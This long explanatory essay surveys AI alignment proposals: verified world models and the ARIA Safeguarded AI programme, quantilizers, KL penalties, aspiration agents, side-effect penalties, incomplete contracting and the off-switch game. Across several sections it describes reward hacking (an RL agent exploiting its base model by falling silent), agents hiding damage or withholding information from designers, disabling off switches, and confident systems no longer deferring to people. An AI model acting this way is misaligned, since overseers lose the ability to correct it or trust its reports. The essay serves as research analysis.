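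The plan depends partly on a *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, which is that people can build a world model that they understand as well as they do existing science, and that is accurate enough about the dynamics that matter. The plan also depends on software that can check policies against such a model, and on training AI systems to work within a time limit so that they don't permanently determine the world's future.

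The approach accounts for values through the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions). According to this hypothesis, people can identify a set of understandable features of the histories in the model that can feasibly be kept near zero with technology within the reach of science. The hypothesis also holds that if all these features stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe. The reservoir would need only one feature, the largest amount by which storage ever exceeds 100.

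The hypothesis is attractive because a list of prohibitions can be much shorter than a description of a good life. According to *Safety First*, safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't occur. Dalrymple has compared the approach to protecting someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which takes no understanding of music. He hopes to find something similar in *boundaries*, formal descriptions of where a person or group ends and its surroundings begin. A rule against breaching them might cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Such omissions are deliberate, because the aim is to limit some of the worst outcomes and preserve a minimum of good ones. Dalrymple expects that humanity will need a fuller account of its values later.

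The decibel limit works because physiologists already know how noise damages hearing. Nobody has a comparable list for threats to humanity. In davidad's view, if any of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan would fail rather than cause a catastrophe. This seems right for the hypothesis about checking, because a checker that is too slow never delivers a proof. A feature missing from the model is more dangerous because the proof would still succeed, and people might discover the omission only through the harm it caused.

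One reader of the post tried to restate the plan with a small task. The system must prove that its policy puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and has no other large effect, in every model in a set. The set has to be wide enough that any harmful policy fails in at least one model, and narrow enough that some useful policy passes in all of them. In the reservoir example, allowing an inflow of 20 makes the set too wide, because no useful policy passes in every model. The reader thought that if the idea works, somebody should be able to show it on a toy problem first, and reported that Dalrymple seemed to agree.

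### Whether predicting safety means predicting everything

When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' abstract appeared on a discussion forum, one critic replied that conservatism helps very little. Suppose an AI system writes code, and the specification forbids it to exploit security flaws that nobody else has discovered. A model that can't tell such an exploit from harmless code has to reject both, so nobody can run any code. The critic thought a model that could tell them apart would need to be nearly as intelligent as the system it checks.

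A defender of the paper answered that the model has to predict only the variables the specification depends on, and only for outputs the system might produce. An engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. People can also be confident about part of a description while knowing almost nothing about the rest. A randomly chosen building almost certainly has a door, even though the chance that it has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million.

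The critic objected that anything might lie on the causal path to a safety variable, which is true of some specifications but not others. A rule that the system never communicates outside a trusted channel concerns a limited set of cables, radios and other physical signals, and the model can treat everything beyond them as unknown. A rule that the system never persuades anyone to do harm can't be limited this way, because the harm can start from any conversation. The critic also pointed out that engineers already have tools for checking bridges and some properties of code, so a new world model is useful only for problems those tools can't handle. The defender suggested drug development, where a detailed model of the human body might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, but acknowledged that nobody has such a model yet.

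*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the more general reply that an AI system able to escape human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can predict the world well enough for that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that people could audit such a model. The paper concedes that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict, especially when modelling people. Its remedy, the class of possible behaviours, keeps the model readable but makes it less precise, and the resulting loss of performance will vary by task.

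### Physics, bodies and a robot factory

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) starts with what verification has achieved so far. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate the paper cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so the proof didn't cover the other 80%. Driverless cars also have no proof that they won't crash, despite heavy investment.

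Biology looks far harder. In 2022, perhaps the most advanced simulation of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the body's starting condition. Scientists at Google who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that this kind of modelling would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

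One comment on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and his co-authors propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could do that by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating a body. But the paper also gives a broader example, in which an AI system uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to judge whether any given sequence could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. Dickson's objection does apply to that example. A cautious developer could approve only sequences close to known harmless ones, but would then reject many of the new medicines that make such a system worth having.

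Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He also argued that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. Another commenter answered that those models rely on experiments at every level, so nobody could work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure.

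The more damaging reply was about software. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification for any input. It is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to cover that database too. Designing for verification therefore mainly protects the systems designed that way. This suits Omohundro's stated aim of securing infrastructure against attacks by AI better than it suits the aim of proving that a general AI system will always act safely.

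An AI-designed factory that makes robots needs both kinds of proof, and some sceptics consider designing one about the least that a useful advanced system should manage. Inside the factory, a conservative model works well. Suppose people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, and a robot arm takes half a second to stop. The arm can't hit anyone if it begins to stop whenever a person comes within a metre of the space it could sweep through before stopping. Nobody has to predict where the worker is going, but the arm will often stop unnecessarily.

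The proof becomes much harder once the robots leave the factory. They will work in homes that the model doesn't describe, for owners with their own purposes, and attackers may alter their software. A model that allows for all of this may well rule out every robot strong enough to be useful. A narrower model would require the detailed knowledge of people and places that the conservative approach is meant to avoid. The factory could still guarantee a limit on each robot's speed and force, which would be useful but much weaker than a proof that the robot is safe.

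### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to Dalrymple's ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's early 2024 thesis largely replaced his 2022 plan. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified check on what the system does.

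In November 2025, Dalrymple dropped the programme's imminent selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, and chose to broaden the tools instead. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had kept exceeding his expectations, and he now expected many of the capabilities he wanted to arrive without the programme's help. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

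A revised thesis followed in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tooling. Nora Ammann, the programme director, repeats the point about rapid progress and adds that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient. Neither reason is a finding that conservative models don't work, and the new thesis still relies on such models. It calls for models that combine known and unknown probabilities, and for specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

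The revised programme concentrates on software and on *cyber-physical* systems, in which software controls machinery such as a power grid. Its first focus is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had shown about a decade earlier that verification can make software meaningfully secure. These are favourable cases for a conservative model, because engineers can often say in advance which variables safety depends on.

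Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027. A regulator who accepts a vendor's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof describes the machine the vendor delivered. This is one of Dickson's objections, and Ammann lists it as an open problem.

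## Partial goals with limits on optimisation and side effects

Several researchers hope to build AI systems that pursue a partial goal, with limits on effort or side effects. A workshop painting one car pink works in roughly this way. It does not need a full account of its customer's values or a model of the town. The painters put in a moderate effort, leave the rest of the street alone and stop when the car is pink.

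### Tasks that come to an end

*Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a general AI system that follows a series of orders from people. Each order must be achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a *genie*, as opposed to a *sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals on its own. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink, which the system should carry out without filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

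The main advantage of partial goals is that they are easier to specify. Explaining to a system how to cure cancer without killing patients or doing other damage is hard, but it may be simpler than explaining everything that matters. Such a system, called a genie, also needs only as much power as its task requires, and it can ask its users about doubtful cases if it notices them. Arbital describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The approach also brings a moral hazard, because people who command a powerful, obedient machine face a continuing temptation to misuse it.

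One variant, the *behaviourist genie*, would understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology but would model human minds only in very limited ways. Its designers would leave this large gap in its world model on purpose.

In the comments on the same page, a sceptic doubts that a system can carry out instructions harmlessly without accurately predicting what its user would call harm. The reply describes a cautious genie that makes a burrito on request, although it can't predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. The genie tries not to change things needlessly, and it reports any large effects it expects so that people can check them. According to the reply, this is plausibly much easier than learning the whole of human value, though still not easy. The argument needs a definition of "not trying too hard" or "not changing too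 much" that doesn't itself depend on the whole of human value.

### Why "good enough" permits extreme plans

Capping the utility a system can get from a goal does not by itself stop it from optimising too hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the system is never quite certain that it has succeeded. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and it can always raise the chance a little further with spare cars, spare paint and guards. If every extra unit of energy makes success slightly more likely, the system has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

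*Satisficing* avoids this by accepting any plan above a threshold, such as an expected utility of 0.95. The workshop's ordinary plan passes, but so does a plan that takes over the factory to reach 0.99999999. The rule does not favour either plan, and a search program can return its highest-ranked plan as easily as a random acceptable one.

A satisficer can also reach its threshold by building a maximiser or by turning itself into one. One comment on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) adds that a helper built to gather resources may keep going after the satisficer has reached its threshold. Designers could forbid helpers, but it's hard to distinguish a tool from a second optimiser because, as Arbital points out, even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a target. A list of forbidden plans would have the same problem as the list of forbidden breakages in the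 vase example.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule that favours ordinary plans without needing a list of the extraordinary ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* over actions, such as how likely a human trader would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, weighted by the base distribution.

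Suppose the base distribution gives action a the probability γ(a). The quantilizer discards most actions and scales up the rest, so it picks a with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

The designers need a base distribution whose average harm is low, but they don't need to know c. Given such a distribution, the bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

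Suppose human movers carried a box across a room a thousand times and broke a vase on four of those trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies one of the ten fastest trips at random. If haste caused the breakages and all four are among those ten, the breakage rate rises from 0.4% to 40%, the hundredfold increase that the bound allows. If the breakages happened on slow trips by clumsy movers, the rate falls to zero. No mover threw the box, so the quantilizer won't either, even if throwing it would be faster.

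If a base distribution causes harm once in a million actions, setting q = 0.01 limits the rate to one in ten thousand. For a system that takes a thousand actions a day, the expected number of harms could be as high as one every ten days, compared with one in almost three years under the base distribution.

Taylor also proved that no rule can do better on the same information, a result that *Explained simply quantilizers* considers more important than the general advice to stay near a safe policy. Suppose some other rule picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. That action might be the source of all the harm, in which case the rule would exceed the bound. Any rule that guarantees the bound must therefore keep every action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward possible within those caps by giving the highest-ranked actions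 their maximum allowed probability first.

A comment on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A simple approximation is to draw N actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest proxy reward. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times γ(a), and a hundred draws give the same hundredfold bound as q = 0.01. The drawback is the extra computation, since the system must generate and score a hundred candidates for every action it takes.

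### Rare successes and long tasks

A quantilizer is only as useful as the best actions in its base distribution. If one human trader in a hundred makes good trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds them. If one research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. With a base harm rate of one in a million, the bound on expected harms is then a thousand per action, which is no protection. Arbital raises a related worry, that a quantilizer would fail to achieve any good long-run outcome that is currently very improbable. The method is therefore much better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well than to tasks that people hope a superintelligent system will do because no human can.

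Long tasks create a second difficulty. Suppose a harm requires two unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the base distribution, so people cause it once in a million attempts. A system that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01 can raise each probability to one in ten. The harm then occurs once in a hundred attempts, which is ten thousand times as often. If the harm required a third such action, this ratio could be another hundred times higher.

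Quantilizing over whole plans instead of single actions restores the hundredfold bound. But choosing from the best hundredth of a distribution provides log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection, which have to cover the entire plan. A year's work chosen this way would look much like an ordinary human year with a few good decisions in it.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to tasks with many steps, treating it as ordinary optimisation with an extra penalty in the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) The post gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so computation isn't the obstacle. This method generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs of separate rounds are independent, which they aren't in the two-step example.

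### Goldilocks' Law

The lower bound on information that Marklund and colleagues proved applies to a system that maximises its proxy without restraint. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system under restraint. It starts from P₀, an even spread over the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. The system then chooses the distribution over policies that maximises

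λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P || P₀).

The KL term, which measures the difference between distributions and also appears in their first theorem, penalises departures from P₀. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e raised to λ times its proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

According to the theorem, for any information budget K > 0, however small, there is some proxy carrying at most K bits about the true reward, and some λ > 0, for which the system does better than contemporary value. The only substantive condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how good they really are.

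Marklund and colleagues prove this with a proxy that combines a weak copy of the true reward with much stronger random noise. When λ is tiny, the noise averages out, so optimising slightly for the proxy helps on average. It helps more when the starting policies differ more in true value.

The theorem shows that a helpful setting exists but not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. The proof also uses a proxy chosen so that its errors are unrelated to the true reward. Errors from human raters who like confident answers, for example, may not have this property.

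An invented example shows how narrow the helpful range can be. Of a million starting policies, 500,000 have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. Another 499,999 have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The last one has a disastrous true value of −1 but a proxy reward of 10.

| λ | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
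| 1.2 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 5.81 | −0.29 |
| 2.0 | 9.92 | −0.99 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table, so designers who watched only that column would see no reason to stop. To find the best λ, they have to measure the true value, which the proxy was supposed to replace. They can do this by starting tests at low optimisation pressure and raising it gradually, as long as they survive the first setting that is too high.

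In the same example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks the disaster once in 10,000 draws and achieves an average true value of 0.60. It does better than the exponential rule because it uses only the ranking of the policies. The exponential rule also responds to the size of the proxy reward, which can be wrong by a very large amount.

Marklund and colleagues name two restraints already in use: keeping a policy close to a base policy and stopping its training early. They accept that both also limit how much good the system can do.

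### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models have for years used a KL penalty to limit optimisation. The penalty keeps a model close to its original version, which only predicts human text, while reinforcement learning raises the model's reward.

A limit on KL divergence is a weaker restraint than a quantilizer. KL measures an average difference, so a policy can stay close on average while making one rare action vastly more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the base distribution causes some harm once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand. Another policy with the same divergence could cause it about 38% of the time. Even a limit of 1 nat would allow the harm nearly 10% of the time.

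Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further problem when the base policy is an imitation of people. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, with a KL divergence from person to imitator of only 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but the divergence from system to person, which is the direction that matters for safety, is infinite because the system sometimes does what the person never would.

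Their main theorem states the problem in general terms, for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any event that has never happened in the system's history, each hypothesis about the person has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts single-minded pursuit of reward.

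The twin's program is Δ bits longer because it needs extra code to define the reward, recognise the event, search for a good plan and fix how much reward to aim for. Past data can't count against the twin, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far. The imitator must therefore give the twins a share of at least about 2^−Δ. Once the event occurs, the system can pursue reward with a KL divergence of roughly Δ bits from the imitator, however careful the real people were.

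More training data barely helps. As the data comes to include more simple events, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes a little longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher chatting with a student, whose lines came from the untrained model. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each chat lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from the untrained model at 10 or 20 nats per chat.

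With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Nearly all of the agent's KL divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because after that the base model also assigned high probability to silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

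The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. In longer chats with the same 20-nat total, empty replies became more frequent, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the per-token average.

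A budget of 10 nats lets a system adopt behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 chats. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often people do this, and the agent exploited the error. Their estimate is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

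The experiment supports the claim that a small amount of optimisation can push a predictor into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. It doesn't test whether seeking reward is itself simple enough to require so little optimisation, as the authors acknowledge. The behaviour it produced, a teacher being rude, is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

How much the theorem matters depends on Δ. If the extra program takes 1,000 bits, the full switch to pursuing reward requires about 690 nats. A lifetime limit of 20 nats would keep the probability of that switch to around 3%. But if the system may use 20 nats for every 256 tokens, as in the experiment, it can reach 690 nats in fewer than 9,000 tokens.

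A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose once for its whole life would raise the twins' share of 2^−1000 only a hundredfold, leaving it negligible. One that quantilized each action separately could raise that share by a factor of about 2^1000 in about 150 steps.

The paper's remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the imitator uses 70% and 10%. It asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the set contains the true description of the person, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and no finite KL budget can raise that probability.

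Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. Nobody could test the method, because its exact form is intractable and nobody knew a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles of models as a possible step, but hesitate to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible.

### Aiming at a range

Quantilizers and KL penalties still favour actions that score higher on a proxy. Jobst Heitzig and co-authors want to remove that pressure altogether. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that have no utility function, because there may be no objective function that would make a general AI system behave morally. The designers instead give the agent an *aspiration*, such as delivering an expected 20 boxes, or between 18 and 22.

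An agent can aim at such a target without maximising anything. Suppose it calculates that the lowest expected total it can now achieve is 0 and the highest is 50. A target of 20 is 40% of the way up that range. The agent then takes an action that is equally likely to lead to a good day, when the range is 0 to 60, or a bad day, when the range is 0 to 40. It still aims 40% of the way up, which is 24 on the good day and 16 on the bad one, so the average is 20.

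Many different plans will usually hit the target. This is also true of satisficing, which allows the agent to choose an extreme plan. Heitzig and co-authors would choose among the plans using explicit safety criteria, whereas a quantilizer would choose at random. The agent's safety then depends largely on those criteria, which have to describe what makes a plan dangerous.

This way of hitting the target also depends on the accuracy of the agent's own world model. To place 20 on the scale, the agent must work out the top of the scale, which is what a maximiser would achieve, even though it won't act like one. If it thinks the highest possible total is 50 when it's really 100, following the 40% mark can take it well past 20.

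An agent with a modest target can still come into conflict with people. If it aims to make only a few trillion paperclips, humanity may be in its way just as much as if it aimed to make as many as possible.

### Penalising side effects

The other way to make a partial goal safe is to limit what the system changes outside its task. Under the scoring rule from the vase example, the robot earns 6 points for going straight through the vase and 4 for going round it. A general penalty for disturbing the room could make going round score higher, without a specific rule about vases.

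*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises a loss of options. For any two states x and y, let R(x; y) be 1 if the robot can get from x to y straight away, less if it takes time and 0 if it's impossible. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′, which is how things would stand if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)).

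Suppose that only the vase matters, that delays don't count, and that the vase can be on the left shelf, on the right shelf, on the floor or in pieces. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. Once it's broken, the robot can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. Moving the vase from one shelf to the other carries no penalty, because the robot can move it back. If the designers multiply the penalty by a weight β, the straight route is worth 6 − 0.75β, and the robot goes round when β is above about 2.7.

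The same rule also penalises cracking an egg for an omelette, because that is just as irreversible. It does not penalise reversible harms, such as locking the owner out for an afternoon. It also treats all states as equally important, and a realistic room has far too many states to list.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These can be random, and nobody needs to want them achieved. For each goal i, the robot learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the robot maximises

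R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ now sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose one auxiliary goal requires an unbroken vase and the other is to stand by the door, and the robot could expect to score 10 points on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first score to zero and doesn't change the second. The penalty is λ × 10/20, so if λ is above 4, the robot prefers to go around the vase, assuming the detour affects neither goal.

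Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the robot gains ability. Taking the keys to every other room or disabling an off switch that somebody was about to press would help with many possible goals. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't discourage either action.

The first tests used very small simulated worlds, including the box-pushing puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. AUP agents solved such puzzles without making the irreversible push. SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019, is a larger set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent has to build or remove certain patterns, and its side-effect score depends on how much it disturbs the others.

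Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported in 2020 that AUP with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal let agents finish these tasks with many fewer side effects and only modestly worse performance. This is encouraging evidence that designers may need to specify little about values. It is weaker evidence that AUP would work outside SafeLife, because SafeLife's rules never change and an agent can break things there while learning without doing real harm.

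### What a penalty has to predict

Both penalties reduce the information needed about values, but they require predictions of what each action changes. If the robot's world model doesn't include the fact that vases break, neither penalty will protect the vase.

The do-nothing baseline is itself a prediction of what would have happened if the robot had stood still. This is easy to predict in a quiet room, but much harder in an office where people would have reacted to the robot's inaction. Doing nothing also isn't always safe.

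The choice of baseline can also create perverse incentives. Suppose a robot's task is to lift a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end, and it is penalised for any difference from a world in which it never acted. In that world the vase breaks, so once the robot has its reward for the rescue, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A system that cured a disease would have a similar reason to make sure the patients died anyway.

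AUP removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing *from the present moment*. After the rescue, an idle robot leaves the vase safe, so putting it back counts as a change. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the robot shoves a trolley that will hit the vase in ten seconds. Right after the shove, the robot could still catch the trolley, so its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal of keeping the vase whole hardly falls. Ten seconds later, no action can save the vase, so doing nothing is no better than any other action. The vase breaks, and the robot receives almost no penalty at any step.

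Designers can fix this by predicting what would happen after each action if the robot then did nothing. The forecast includes the trolley hitting the vase, so the robot is penalised as soon as it shoves the trolley. The forecast has to cover at least the time that the slowest harm that matters takes to occur, which is ten seconds for the trolley but could be decades for a chemical in groundwater.

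The auxiliary goals also have to be sensitive to the things people care about. A goal defined on camera images is affected by a shattered vase but not by a deleted backup file. Designers can choose better goals if they know what matters, but each such choice requires some of the information about values that the method was meant to do without. Random goals don't require it, and they probably work best where most harms also reduce the ability to do many other things, as breaking a machine does. They are less suited to harms like reading somebody's diary, which leaves the room unchanged and gives the reader more information.

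An impact penalty is itself a proxy, and a strong optimiser will exploit its flaws. An agent that minimises its measured impact as far as it can may search through very strange plans for a tiny further reduction. Arbital therefore recommends giving the system a small, clearly achievable goal and an impact penalty, and having it optimise both only mildly, so that a subtle mistake in either is less likely to do serious damage.

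## Incomplete goals that people fill in later

Designers have to choose an impact penalty, or a quantilizer's base distribution, before the system starts work. Other researchers propose leaving the goal incomplete on purpose and letting people fill it in as the system works. Employers already do this, since they don't give new workers a full list of what to do and what to avoid.

### What contracts leave out

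*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists' ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, which enforceably fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. It would align the two parties perfectly, but nobody can write one. The drafters can't think of every circumstance, and each extra clause takes effort. No court could verify some of the things that matter, such as how carefully somebody worked. The parties may also leave a question for renegotiation or a judge because they expect to know more later.

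Most of these reasons also apply to rewards. Designers overlook side effects, run out of engineering time, or want something that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat misspecified rewards as normal, not just as a result of poor engineering. They also borrow a warning from economics that if a worker has one task that is easy to measure and another that isn't, strong incentives for the first can ruin performance on the second, so weaker incentives may be better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes also relies on competition between tasks.

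Human contracts work despite their gaps because other institutions, such as courts and social norms, fill those gaps. Suppose a person takes the box-moving job and is paid a fixed amount per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. When a vase is in her path, she walks around it, because her employer could charge her for breaking it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. These consequences in effect add a term to the contract, and that term depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind if she broke the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will make them worse.

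Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They would instead build a system that can predict how the community would judge an action in context and that counts predicted condemnation as a loss. The specification then has to cover much less, but the system's world model has to cover more, including people's reactions.

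The comparison fails on enforcement. A robot has no wages or reputation to lose, so a court or a neighbour's criticism gives it no reason to change. Designers would have to build in a substitute for shame. If the robot loses points for disapproval it expects to receive, it can avoid the loss by hiding the broken vase. Basing the loss on what people would think if they knew about the vase removes the benefit of hiding it, but that is harder to train because people can only judge what they see.

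An employer who wants to change a contract usually pays the worker to agree, and the old contract sets the terms of the bargain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a highly strategic AI system might likewise have to be "bought out" of its original reward function. It might even withhold information that it predicts its designers would use to rewrite the reward. People can fill in such a system's goal later only if it has some reason to accept the changes.

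### The off-switch game

In an *assistance game*, a person and a system share one utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts out uncertain and learns about the function from her behaviour. This gives it a reason to accept her corrections, because they are evidence about its own goal.

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed a small version called the *off-switch game*. When considering an action, the system can take it at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the system off.

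Suppose the action is worth +10 or −12 to her, with equal chance. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the system defers and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The system does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off, because the decision then uses her knowledge.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

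[10(1 − e) − 12e] / 2 = 5 − 11e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 5/11, or about 45%, so she can be a rather poor judge and still be worth asking.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general version for a system that learns a person's utility from her choices. If she never errs, deferring to her is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes errs, the system defers only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then not always.

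### When the system becomes sure

This result leads to the main objection to assistance games. The system is supposed to learn, and as it learns, it has less reason to defer. In the example, the values change as follows when the system becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
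|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Above about 92% confidence, the system acts without consulting a person who errs 10% of the time. Consulting someone who never errs also becomes less useful as confidence rises, and at 99% it gains only 0.12, so the system stops asking if her time is worth more than that. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when messages have a cost, a fully certain system never defers, even to a person who makes no errors.

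If the system's confidence is justified, none of this is a failure, because it overrules her only where she would probably be making a mistake by her own standards. The danger is that a system that has learned a slightly wrong account of her preferences from thousands of examples may be just as confident, and then stop consulting the one person who could correct it.

One reply is to build systems that track their uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a thousand cases in which a system learned from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its single best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Three versions that approximated the whole range of plausible utilities sometimes did, and the differences among them were small. This approach deals with false confidence that comes from discarding uncertainty, but it doesn't help when the person's real preferences aren't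 among the possibilities the system considers.

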